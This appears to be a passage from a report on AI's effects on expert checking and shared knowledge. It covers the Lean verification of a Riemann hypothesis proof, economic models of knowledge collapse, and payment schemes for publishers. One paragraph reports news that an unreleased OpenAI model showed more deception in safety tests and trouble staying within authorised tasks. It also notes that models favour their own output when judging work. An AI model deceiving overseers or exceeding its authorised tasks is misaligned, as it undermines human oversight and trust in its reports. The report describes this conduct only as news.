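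On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every second without a break would need more than six months to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after four checks:

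1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and found that it compiled without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was the same as Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

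*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results of many of these checks. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI coding tool, but nobody has to trust that tool, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun them. Using several checkers also guards against faults in Lean itself, which has had at least one that could have let a false proof through.

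In this case people had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if written for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A true statement that was much easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

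The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra, needs about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Still, 5,600 lines are far less to read than a whole proof, so formal proof reduces expert work even where it can't remove it.

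Readers also have to check that the code proves the main result. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A journalist or an official who read "checked in Lean" could easily think that the main theorem had been checked.

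### Tests that run code, and AI critics

Automated tests can check a program without an expert once someone has written them, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. Suppose an AI system writes a program that calculates drug doses, and the program passes 500 tests, all for adults. It could still calculate a dangerous dose for a child. A pharmacist would probably ask about children at once, while a programmer might not. Someone also has to decide what the program should do when a patient's weight is missing, because test results can't determine that.

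Outside software, running a calculation proves less, because a program can correctly compute the wrong quantity. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark in theoretical physics, compares models with and without software tools. The tools greatly reduced calculation errors, but conceptual errors stayed at a similar level.

AI critics are models that read a piece of work and point out possible errors. The STOC conference offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini to find technical mistakes before they submitted papers for 2026 (*Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*). A critic can save an expert a lot of time, because confirming a sign error on page 40 is usually much quicker than finding it. In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra's answers also happened to lead the experts to errors in their own solutions.

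AI can also make grading more accurate. Ansari and colleagues audited two benchmarks that used fixed rules to compare answers, and found that grading mistakes caused 88 of the 130 apparent errors. On a third benchmark, where an AI judge helped with the grading, such mistakes caused 3 of 22. The benchmarks had different questions, which limits the comparison, but an AI judge is clearly better suited than fixed rules to recognising that two formulas are equal.

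A person still has to decide whether each objection is right and how much it matters. A critic that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since it may have missed an error. Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a model is a poor judge of its own work. A critic from another developer may help, though two models trained on much the same text could share a misconception. It is therefore safest to have the critic add to an expert's list of problems while the expert keeps looking for others.

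### Reporters who cover AI companies

Journalists oversee AI companies without testing the models themselves. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed more deception in internal safety tests and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

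The technical judgement in these stories came from people inside the companies. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources, and the reporter's job was to persuade them to talk and to compare their accounts. That work also takes expertise, because a reporter has to know enough about AI to tell a serious test failure from an office quarrel, and enough about companies to ask why a source is talking. Readers can't check unnamed sources, and employees worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of the staff. Reporters also can't stop a release themselves, though they can inform the regulators, customers and investors who might.

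The loss of local papers matters more for scrutiny of how public bodies use AI than for coverage of AI companies. The closure of a weekly paper in Illinois does not affect how national outlets such as The Wall Street Journal and Axios cover those companies. But if a police department adopts software that writes its reports, or a city's chatbot gives residents misleading advice, a national reporter will seldom hear of it unless someone local notices first. National coverage may also suffer later if fewer reporters learn the work at small papers.

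### How many experts oversight needs

The number of people needed depends mostly on whether they check a model once or check its work every day. The table compares three real projects with an illustrative estimate for the United States, which assumes five competent checkers in each of roughly 6,000 hospitals, two in each county's courts and one at each newspaper.

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Writing 50 physics problems (TheoPhysEval) | 32 |
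| Auditing six physics benchmarks (Ansari and colleagues) | 39 |
| Selecting a year's papers (STOC) | 99, plus outside reviewers |
| Checking AI in hospitals (illustration) | 30,000 |
| Checking AI in county courts (illustration) | 6,200 |
| Checking AI at newspapers (illustration) | 5,400 |

Ten evaluations the size of TheoPhysEval would need about 320 contributors, and a few hundred experts could build a much larger one. A general decline in the number of trained people would hardly prevent this, because developers can recruit worldwide and pay well. Finding the right specialists is harder. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 questions, partly because they lacked experts in the necessary subfields. Their team also included many graduate researchers, so this work depends on universities continuing to train physicists.

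Everyday checking is a much bigger task, and a hospital can't consult a specialist on another continent each time a doctor signs a report. Most of the people in the illustration already work in these places, so the immediate shortage is of time. Suppose an AI system drafts 200 scan reports a day and a radiologist needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take her ten hours, which is longer than a working day, while checking a random sample of ten would take half an hour.

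Checking only a sample delays the discovery of errors. If 1% of the reports contain a serious error, the hospital produces two such reports a day, and one will turn up in her sample about every ten days. By then the system will have made about 20 serious errors. The delay will be longer if she fails to recognise the error, which is more likely if her skill has faded since the AI arrived. The hospital could instead have her check the reports that the system marks as uncertain, but she would then miss errors in the reports it doesn't mark.

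Answer engines have little effect on the supply of radiologists or judges, whose training and pay don't depend on website visits. For these professions, the greater risks are that hospitals and law firms stop training juniors or leave experienced staff too little time to check AI output properly. Newspapers are more exposed because some of their income depends on website visits. In the illustration, each paper has only one person who can tell when an AI summary of a court ruling is wrong, and a paper with three reporters may not have even one.

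## When the decline would feed on itself

Two economic models from 2026 describe how a shortage of experts or of new writing could keep getting worse rather than level off. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, published in February, AI gives people such good advice that they study less, and the shared knowledge that made study worthwhile shrinks. In Alex Chan's *AI and the Collapse of the www*, from June, websites lose the visits that pay for replacing old content.

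### A stock of knowledge that goes out of date

Acemoglu and colleagues treat each decision as two guesses. One is about something that matters to everybody, such as how risky shares are this year. The other is about the person deciding, such as how soon she will need her savings. Each person makes one decision, and then a new group takes over and inherits what earlier groups learned about the general question. The model has three main quantities:

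- X is the stock of general knowledge. It measures the precision of the community's shared estimate, so 1/X is the variance of the error. When X is 1, the estimate has a 68% chance of being close enough for a good decision. When X is 4, the chance is 95%.
- E is the total effort that people in the community put into learning during one period. Multiplying it by λ gives the amount it adds to X.
- τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about a person's own circumstances.

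The stock changes from one period to the next according to this rule:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases or financial products appear. Suppose Σ² is 0.1, X is 2 and λE is 0.5. Effort raises X to 2.5, which makes the variance 1/2.5, or 0.4. Change in the world then adds 0.1 to the variance, bringing it to 0.5 and returning X to 2. X repeats this cycle every period as long as effort stays the same.

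If λE is 2 in every period, X settles near 3.6. If nobody makes any effort, 1/X grows by 0.1 each period, so X falls from 3.6 to about 0.8 after ten periods and 0.1 after a hundred, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. X falls even though the old books survive, because the world they describe has changed.

### How a tipping point arises

When effort is a fixed input, setting it lower just lowers the stock. A feedback loop appears once people choose their effort based on what they get for it, which depends on both X and τ.

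Suppose the shared estimate is good enough 80% of the time, and studying raises a person's chance of judging her own circumstances correctly from 50% to 70%. If a good decision requires both a good enough estimate and a correct judgment, studying raises her chance of making one by 16 percentage points (0.8 × 0.2). If the estimate is good enough only 40% of the time, the gain is 8 points. A higher X therefore makes effort more worthwhile.

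AI advice has the opposite effect. If it judges her circumstances correctly 90% of the time and studying would raise that only to 93%, studying improves her chance of deciding well by 2.4 points. She has good reason to stop, because with the advice alone she decides well 72% of the time, compared with 56% when she studied without it. Studying would also have added a little to X, but almost all of that benefit goes to other people, so she ignores it.

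The table shows how this can produce a tipping point in a community without AI advice, with Σ² fixed at 0.1. It assumes that people respond very strongly, cutting effort by about 10% when the return to effort falls by 1%. That return is proportional to the chance that the shared estimate is good enough.

| X now | Effort people choose (λE) | Effort needed to keep X level | What happens to X |
|---|---|---|---|
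| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | Falls |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | Falls |
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Holds, but any small change pushes it further away |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | Rises |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.29 | Rises |
| 3.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Holds, and recovers from small changes |
| 4 | 2.29 | 2.67 | Falls |

The tipping point is 1.3. A community that starts above it ends up at 3.6, and one that starts below it drifts towards zero.

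Better AI advice reduces the effort people choose at every level of X. If it reduces effort by 10%, the tipping point rises to 1.5 and the healthy level falls to 3.3. At 20% they are 1.7 and 2.8. At about 25% they meet near 2.2, and with any larger reduction no level above zero can last. As AI improved, X would fall gradually from 3.6 to 2.2, and then one more small improvement would make it fall to zero. Nothing in the gradual decline would show how close X was to collapse.

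### The conditions for collapse

This trap exists only if effort responds strongly to its return, with an elasticity above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when the return falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% lower return reduces effort by about a third.

The figure of 4 comes from how effort scales when X is very small. The effort needed to maintain X is then proportional to X². The chance that the shared estimate is good enough is proportional to √X, and the effort people choose is proportional to that chance raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 4, the chosen effort is also proportional to X². With a higher elasticity, it shrinks faster than the effort needed as X falls, so a small stock can't recover.

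Even with a high elasticity, the stock collapses from every starting point only if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. The threshold is higher where more people pool what they learn, but in very large communities each doubling in size raises it by the same small amount. If the elasticity is below 4, a small stock always recovers. Better AI still lowers the level at which it settles, and extremely accurate advice would leave very little.

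The critical elasticity also depends on how closely public contributions follow private effort. In an extension of the model where halving effort cuts the public contribution to a quarter, an elasticity above 2 is enough for the decline to feed on itself. On Stack Overflow, new questions almost disappeared while programmers went on solving problems, which suggests that public contributions can fall much faster than effort. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, and AI would erode shared knowledge there without eliminating it.

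Not all answer engines are harmful in this model. An AI Overview that explains how bonds work mostly spreads general knowledge, which raises X and makes people more willing to study. A chatbot that chooses bonds for a user based on her bank statements raises τ. Many products do both. Acemoglu and colleagues find that very accurate AI still depletes X when it also pools knowledge better, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for people studying less.

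Pooling beliefs through an AI can also make learning worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who form beliefs partly by averaging those of others, and an AI that trains on their beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no broad range of training weights reliably improves learning across different situations, probably because people repeat the AI's answer and the AI then counts the repetition as new evidence. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one question.

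### A limit on the accuracy of AI advice

In the model, each user gains from more accurate advice, but beyond some point the loss of shared knowledge outweighs those gains. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random error to the AI's personal recommendations. The regulator first imposes a moratorium, blocking these recommendations completely so that people have to learn for themselves, and then permanently caps their accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

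The MIT Stone Center describes the two-phase policy as generally necessary, but in the paper the moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge starts high enough. A moratorium can also come too late. In the table, a community whose stock is below 1.3 keeps losing knowledge even with no AI advice.

Users would lose a good deal. A patient would get a worse answer about her symptoms than the system could have given her, so that people making decisions long after her would benefit. The paper judges policies by average welfare over an endless future, so it gives no weight to what people lose during a moratorium of any finite length, losses that no real government could ignore.

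The cap would also be hard to set. For very large communities, the best accuracy is a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse. That fraction is 80% when the elasticity is 4 and about 91% when it is 10. In the cases where a cap matters most, the regulator would have to set it just below the accuracy that causes collapse, without knowing what that accuracy is.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider the cap politically infeasible. A developer that alone made its product worse would lose customers to the others. An international agreement would have to define accuracy, which has many dimensions, and verify it across borders. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how people may give advice. They prefer better pooling of human knowledge, which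 raises welfare in the model without making anyone's advice worse.

### Content that no longer pays for its replacement

In Chan's account, web content goes out of date, and publishers' income from visits to current pages helps pay for new ones. An AI platform that gives too little weight to future content sends publishers too few visits, and they may then stop replacing content that is expensive to produce.

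For example, a list of travel tips might cost $50 to write and earn $60 from visits over its lifetime, while an investigation might cost $1,000 and earn $1,050. If visits fall by 16%, the list earns just over $50 and still pays for the next one, but the investigation earns only $882. A publisher with no other income could then replace only 88 of every 100 investigations, and after ten rounds it would be producing about 28. The result depends heavily on the margin, because an investigation that used to earn $1,300 would still cover the cost of its replacement.

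Peyronnet works through a similar process with numbers. In his model, an answer engine keeps a share of each page's value and returns the rest to the publisher as visits. In his worked example, the amount of usable content on the open web depends on that share as follows:

| Share the engine keeps | Who would choose it | Content, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A traditional search engine | 92% |
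| 0.54 | A single answer engine that plans for the long run | 63% |
| 0.70 | A single answer engine that considers only today's answers | 33% |
| Above 0.74 | | Shrinks to nothing |

Competition pushes up the share each engine keeps. An engine that holds back bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals use the same web. Two far-sighted engines would each keep 0.62, and five would each keep 0.69. With seven or more short-sighted engines, each would do best to keep everything, whatever the others did. But Peyronnet notes that concentration matters more than the number of engines. Google, with about 90% of the search market, would suffer most of the harm from a poorer web, so it has more reason to hold back than a small rival.

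Peyronnet chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to match data. AI Overviews seem to remove 16% of clicks across all searches. If the share were set to 0.16 to match, content in his example would settle at 87% of the maximum instead of 92%, which is still far from extinction.

User satisfaction would not signal the decline. In the model, users prefer more direct answers for any given state of the web, so their ratings rise as the engine keeps more, even beyond 0.74. But they would be better off in the long run if the engine kept no more than 0.54, because they also depend on content funded by visits.

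### Fewer visits and worse search rankings

Chan's second loop concerns the information that search engines get from visits. When someone stays on a page or returns to the site later, a search engine gets evidence about the quality of the source. An AI answer that replaces the visit removes that evidence. Ordinary search may then rank sources less well, which would give people another reason to use AI and reduce visits further.

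The effect probably varies a great deal between pages. If 60% of a page's visitors are satisfied, a sample of 400 visits measures that share to within about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 10. If a page lost 38% of its visits, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment on searches with an overview, the margin of error would grow by about a quarter. That would hardly matter for a page with a million visitors, but it could matter for a specialist page with a few dozen, whose visits may already be too few for a search engine to tell a careful source from a careless one.

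There is evidence for only one part of the loop, the move from search to AI, and it is mixed. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, 2026) found that wider access to AI search reduced conventional search use by 9.4%. The later paper by Shi, Gu and Zhu found no detectable overall change. Neither result shows that rankings got worse or that worse rankings drove anyone to AI.

### Contributors whom AI does not discourage

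Robbins objects that the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are all alike and live for a single period. Real communities include older experts who spend their time teaching, checking and preserving what others know. She compares them to grandmothers, whose help raising children may have shaped human evolution. AI advice gives these experts little reason to stop this work, because they don't do it for the personal reward that the advice replaces.

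Such a group adds a constant amount to λE in the model. In the earlier table, a constant 0.04, or 2% of the healthy total of 2, removes the trap, and X climbs back to about 3.6 from any starting point. If AI stopped everyone else from learning, the same experts would hold X at about 0.6. Some knowledge would remain, but the shared estimate would be good enough 57% of the time instead of 94%, and people would make much worse decisions.

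This objection doesn't account for the fact that experts grow old and today's novices have to replace them. If AI reduces what those novices learn, as in Ide's model of automated entry-level work, there will eventually be fewer experts.

AI could also make the constant contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues model this in an extension where synthetic data adds a fixed amount to X(t) + λE(t) in each period. If that amount is 0.5, X settles at 2 even if people contribute nothing. More accurate personal advice still lowers X by reducing human effort, but X no longer falls to zero. They consider this assumption most realistic where software can check the result, as in games and formal proofs.

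Kallel and El Louadi regard the original assumption, that AI adds no general knowledge, as the most vulnerable part of the model. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which any biologist can then use. Mathematics in 2026 provides stronger evidence. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in November. The proof settled a general question for everyone, so AI's contribution to mathematics is clearly well above zero, and X could rise even if mathematicians studied less. To keep X where it was, AI has to add as much as the human effort it displaces. It is easy to imagine AI doing this for theorems, but much harder for council votes, because someone has to witness them.

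AI may also raise λ, the amount each unit of human effort adds to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a doctor who uses AI to turn a difficult case into a published report. If enough people did this, they could add more to shared knowledge even if they put in less effort.

*Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and colleagues. In its model, weak AI lowers the quality of what people read because it draws readers away from websites and offers little in return. Sufficiently good AI raises quality because it combines scattered information well. It also makes content cheaper to produce. The number of sources holds steady if costs fall by the same percentage as the share of users who switch to AI. If a quarter of users switch, costs must fall by a quarter. That may be possible for local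 news. If AI summaries let a reporter cover 1.4 times as many council meetings, the cost per meeting falls by 29%. But the model compares two states of the web and doesn't include knowledge going out of date, so it cannot rule out a decline that builds up over time.

### What nobody has measured

The models disagree mainly because each makes different assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured well.

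| Quantity | What depends on it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of effort | Whether the tipping point exists | Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99%, but nobody knows how far the reward for solving problems unaided fell |
| Public knowledge per unit of effort (λ) | How much shared knowledge is lost when people study less | Counts of posts and edits, which don't show their value |
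| Speed at which knowledge goes out of date (Σ²) | How much effort is needed to stand still | No general estimate, and it surely differs between software and anatomy |
| AI's own contribution to general knowledge | Whether X can recover or grow without people | Proofs and protein structures, with no common unit for comparing them with human work |
| Content lost per lost visit | Whether costly content replaces itself | The Craigslist studies, which concern advertising income |
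| Effect of lost visits on search rankings | Whether the second loop exists | None |

Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the elasticity by comparing teams, firms or regions that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would track public contributions, such as documentation and shared explanations, and count people who contribute less separately from those who stop. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this would measure contributions rather than effort, and only in the short run. The method could also record a loss when a programmer has only moved from explaining fixes on a public forum to explaining them in a company chat.

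They also propose a test of the whole mechanism. If shared knowledge is declining in a field where people use AI heavily, they argue, the AI's recommendations there should eventually get worse. If the advice stayed good for long enough, that would count against the model. This would be a fair test of the broader claim that AI depends on human knowledge, but it fits the published equations poorly. In them, the accuracy of the AI's advice about a person's own circumstances (τ) is fixed and doesn't fall with shared knowledge (X). The advice stays accurate but becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. A better test of those equations would examine whether people with equally good AI advice make worse decisions in fields where shared knowledge has declined.

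## Paying publishers and letting them refuse

When an answer engine draws away readers who used to fund publishers' new work, the AI company that runs it could pay the publishers instead. That would protect human knowledge only if the payment replaced enough of the lost income and reached the people who find things out. Someone would also have to make the company pay. A right to refuse the use of their work could help publishers, because they have little to bargain with if they can't withhold it.

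### Private licences

By mid-2024 some publishers were suing AI developers, while many others had signed partnerships with companies such as OpenAI. These companies promised their partners money and promotion of their sites in AI answers, according to Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024).

The largest known news deals are small relative to the publishers' revenue. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly as credits for using OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, or about 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the Times's revenue.

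In the earlier illustration, a daily paper funded mainly by subscribers loses about 1% of its revenue to AI Overviews, so a licence of this size could cover its loss. The news site with mixed income loses 3.2%, and a licence worth the same share of its revenue would replace less than a third of that. So the publishers with the best deals may be among those that needed them least.

Small publishers are mostly left out of licensing deals. A weekly with revenue of $500,000 would earn $5,000 from a licence worth 1% of its revenue, and a lawyer could cost more than that. The AI company would have to negotiate thousands of such contracts, each for a tiny share of the material it uses.

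A licence also pays the rights owner, who may spend the money on debts or dividends. Payment for an archive rewards articles already written. A contract for continuing access to new articles gives the owner more reason to keep reporters, because the buyer can stop paying if the owner stops producing them.

Google has been slower to pay. In December 2025 it announced a pilot that pays a small group of publishers, including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post, and tests AI summaries of their articles in Google News. The pilot gives other publishers no right to payment, and Google can end it.

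### What the courts have decided

An AI company has less reason to buy a licence if it can lawfully copy the work for free. In the United States, whether it can depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, based partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 rulings that treated pirated books differently. One judge held that Anthropic could train on copyrighted books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In a similar case, another judge ruled for Meta even though its books came from pirate sites, but added that the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence.

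Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement compensates for past piracy and creates no continuing payment for training.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

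AI summaries raise a separate issue because copyright protects a writer's wording but not the facts. If an answer engine reports in its own words that a council chose the more expensive bid, the newspaper that discovered this may have no claim, however much the reporting cost. A summary that closely follows an article's structure and phrasing is more likely to infringe. In November 2025, a New York judge let publishers pursue a claim over such summaries against the AI company Cohere, but did not decide whether the summaries infringed.

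Evidence of lost clicks doesn't decide these cases. The researchers who ran an experiment on AI Overviews caution in ProMarket that their results don't establish an antitrust violation or show that any summary is too similar to a copyrighted work.

European Union law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, and many lawyers think this covers AI training. European press publishers have a separate right over online use of their articles. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued in a submission to Britain's competition regulator that publishers' weak bargaining position had undermined that right.

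### Payment per crawl or per citation

Automatic payment could reach publishers too small to negotiate. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a system that let a site set a price for each page an AI crawler requested. The crawler received the page if it agreed to pay, and otherwise received a refusal that included the price. Cloudflare collected the money and passed it on to the site.

The income depends on how often crawlers return. A publisher that received 20,000 requests a day, in line with TollBit's estimate for AI applications, would earn $7,300 a year at a tenth of a cent per request. At a full cent, it would earn $73,000, enough to employ a reporter. But an AI company facing a higher price could fetch each page once, store it and answer a thousand users from the copy.

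Payment per citation follows use more closely. When Perplexity launched a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025, it promised publishers 80% of the revenue, or $4 a month per subscriber, divided according to visits, citations and use by AI agents. If the money were divided by citations alone, and a subscriber's questions produced 400 of them a month, each citation would earn its publisher one cent.

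A flat rate per citation would send much of the money to popular subjects. Sport and entertainment made up about half of all AI Overview citations in the 40-day study described earlier, so they would get about half the money. An article about a waste contract might earn a few cents, and a site that reworded it could earn as much as the newspaper that broke the story.

Enforcement is also uneven. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Companies such as Cloudflare can block crawlers they recognise, but some are disguised as ordinary visitors. Google is harder to charge because it uses the same crawler to collect pages for search and for AI features, and few publishers can block that crawler without losing search traffic they depend on.

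### A royalty for lost visits

Chan proposes that AI platforms pay "visitor-replacement royalties" for the income publishers lose when an answer replaces a visit. This ties the payment to the harm, whereas a publisher may not lose any readers when a crawler requests a page.

At the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a million searches that trigger an overview would produce about 610,000 clicks with the overviews hidden and 380,000 with them shown. If each of the 230,000 lost visits was worth 2 cents, the royalty would be $4,600.

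The value of a visit is the most uncertain part. Advertising at $20 per thousand visits brings in 2 cents per visit. If one visitor in a thousand also subscribes and eventually pays $100, the average visit is worth another 10 cents. The table applies these values to the million searches and to a local news site that would get 50,000 search visits a month without overviews. If 42% of those visits came from searches that trigger an overview, and overviews removed 38% of the visits from those searches, the site would lose about 8,000 visits a month.

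| Assumed value of a visit | Royalty on a million affected searches | Monthly royalty for the local site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents (cheap advertising) | $1,150 | $40 |
| 2 cents (better advertising) | $4,600 | $160 |
| 12 cents (advertising and some subscriptions) | $27,600 | $960 |

If a reporter costs $5,000 a month, a royalty of 2 cents a visit would pay for about 3% of a reporter. The royalty only replaces what the site lost to AI overviews, so it can't restore a newsroom that Craigslist and falling print sales had already emptied.

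The total would be large, but Google could afford it. The company says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If the experiment's rates applied to all of them, 2 cents a visit would come to about $9.7 billion a year, or roughly 4% of Google's search revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. This estimate is crude, since the experiment covered only American desktop users and visits are worth less in many countries. Much of the money would go to sites that produce no new knowledge.

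To estimate how many visits a site loses to overviews, an auditor would need to compare searches with and without them. Google could hide overviews on a random 1% of searches and count the clicks each site received from those searches. The local site would get about 210 visits a month from searches that normally show an overview, against 130 from the same number of searches with overviews left on. The difference of 80 would have a margin of error of about 28 either way, or 35%. Over a year, the margin would shrink to about 10%. For a single specialist page with a few dozen visits, the estimate would be almost useless.

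Google would have reason to understate the loss, and publishers would have reason to exaggerate the value of each visit. An outside auditor would therefore have to choose the comparison searches and see both sides' records. A regulator could appoint the auditor, as banking regulators do, but the auditor's use of Google's logs would need strict limits because they contain people's private searches.

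A royalty would also attract sites that exist only to collect it. Chan pairs the royalty with audits of where content comes from and of human information, and with compensation for "keystone" topics. That compensation could help subjects that few people search for but many decisions depend on. The random comparison would also restore some of the evidence about site quality that search engines lose when people read answers instead of visiting sites.

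### Why buyers may underpay for original work

Even perfectly enforced copyright might not produce good prices. In Dai and colleagues' model, an AI firm buys content from many creators, sets the price for each, and uses the content to estimate the best answer to a question. Every creator makes individual errors, which effort reduces, but some also share a common bias or follow a common fashion. Creators with little of this shared error count as original.

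Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort is worth $1 to the firm. The first unit costs her 10 cents, and each extra unit costs her 10 cents more than the one before. At a price of 50 cents per unit, she supplies 5 units and is paid $2.50. To get a sixth, the firm must pay 60 cents for each of the six, or $3.60 in total. The sixth unit is worth $1 to the firm but adds $1.10 to what it pays, so the firm stops at 5.

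Society would be better off if the original creator supplied 10 units, because each of them costs her no more than the $1 it is worth. She therefore supplies half the ideal effort. This is ordinary buyer power, which would arise with any large customer that has to pay one price for every unit.

Imitators' effort comes closer to the ideal level for them. Their work overlaps, so each additional unit adds less than the last, and the ideal amount is small anyway. If they cut back, the next unit becomes more valuable, which limits how far the firm lets their effort fall. With a very large number of identical imitators, effort settles at about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the gap between 50% and 79% an "originality penalty".

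An original creator may still earn more than an imitator. The penalty is relative to the effort from each creator that would be best for society, and it is larger for people whose work is hardest to replace. A reporter who discovers a cancelled contract seems closer to the original creator, while the tenth site to reword her story is closer to the imitator.

The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together. It would combine a payment for effort with a fixed sum, and divide the money according to how much each creator contributed. In the example, the creator would supply 10 units at a price of $1 a unit, and a fixed payment could divide the gain between her and the firm. Total gains would rise from $3.75 to $5, so both could be better off.

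In the model, the buyer and the intermediary can measure effort or quality, but both are hard to measure in reporting. An investigation that finds no wrongdoing may have taken as much work as one that exposes a scandal. Creators in the model also earn only what the AI firm pays them, so they produce nothing if it pays nothing. Real newspapers have subscribers, so they would lose only part of their income if AI companies paid nothing.

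How an intermediary divides the money also affects what people produce. Ohayon and colleagues study creators who benefit from each other's work through AI. If the creators split a fixed pot in proportion to quality, one who improves her work reduces everyone else's share but also helps rivals whose AI tools reuse it. In some cases no stable pattern of effort exists, because someone can always gain by changing how much effort they make. Paying each creator a preset rate for the quality of her own work avoids this, but finding the best set of rates is computationally hard, and someone still has to measure quality.

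### Collective bargaining and compulsory payment

Musicians already use intermediaries of this kind. ASCAP and BMI license songs on behalf of many writers, so a radio station doesn't have to negotiate with each one. In September 2025 a group of internet companies and publishers launched the RSL Collective to license web content for AI use in a similar way. Dai and colleagues argue that reducing the cost of paperwork isn't enough, because an intermediary also needs enough of the content to resist a powerful buyer. Competition law may also stop publishers from bargaining as a group unless the government grants an exemption.

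Australia tried to strengthen publishers in 2021 with a law that let them bargain together. If talks with a designated platform failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. The government never designated a platform, because Google and Meta signed deals with publishers to avoid designation. Those deals brought publishers a lot of money, but their terms were mostly secret, and Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew them. The government then proposed a charge that large platforms could reduce by paying publishers.

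Canada's law produced a more useful rule for dividing the money. Google agreed in 2023 to pay C$100 million a year, and news organisations receive shares based largely on how many journalists they employ. This rewards employing reporters rather than attracting clicks, so a small paper with three reporters gets about as much per reporter as a national title. But Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and has paid nothing under the law.

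A compulsory licence lets an AI company use publishers' work but requires it to pay a rate set by law or a tribunal. Publishers lose the right to refuse, in return for money that doesn't depend on their bargaining power. Spain passed a law in 2014 that required news aggregators to pay and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google closed Google News there. Calzada and Gil (2020), whom Zhao and Berman cite, found that visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller outlets.

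An answer engine would lose more by leaving, because it can't give a grounded answer about current events without current sources. Google could still stop showing AI answers on news searches in a small country, but that would be much harder if several large markets required payment at once.

### Britain's opt-out rule

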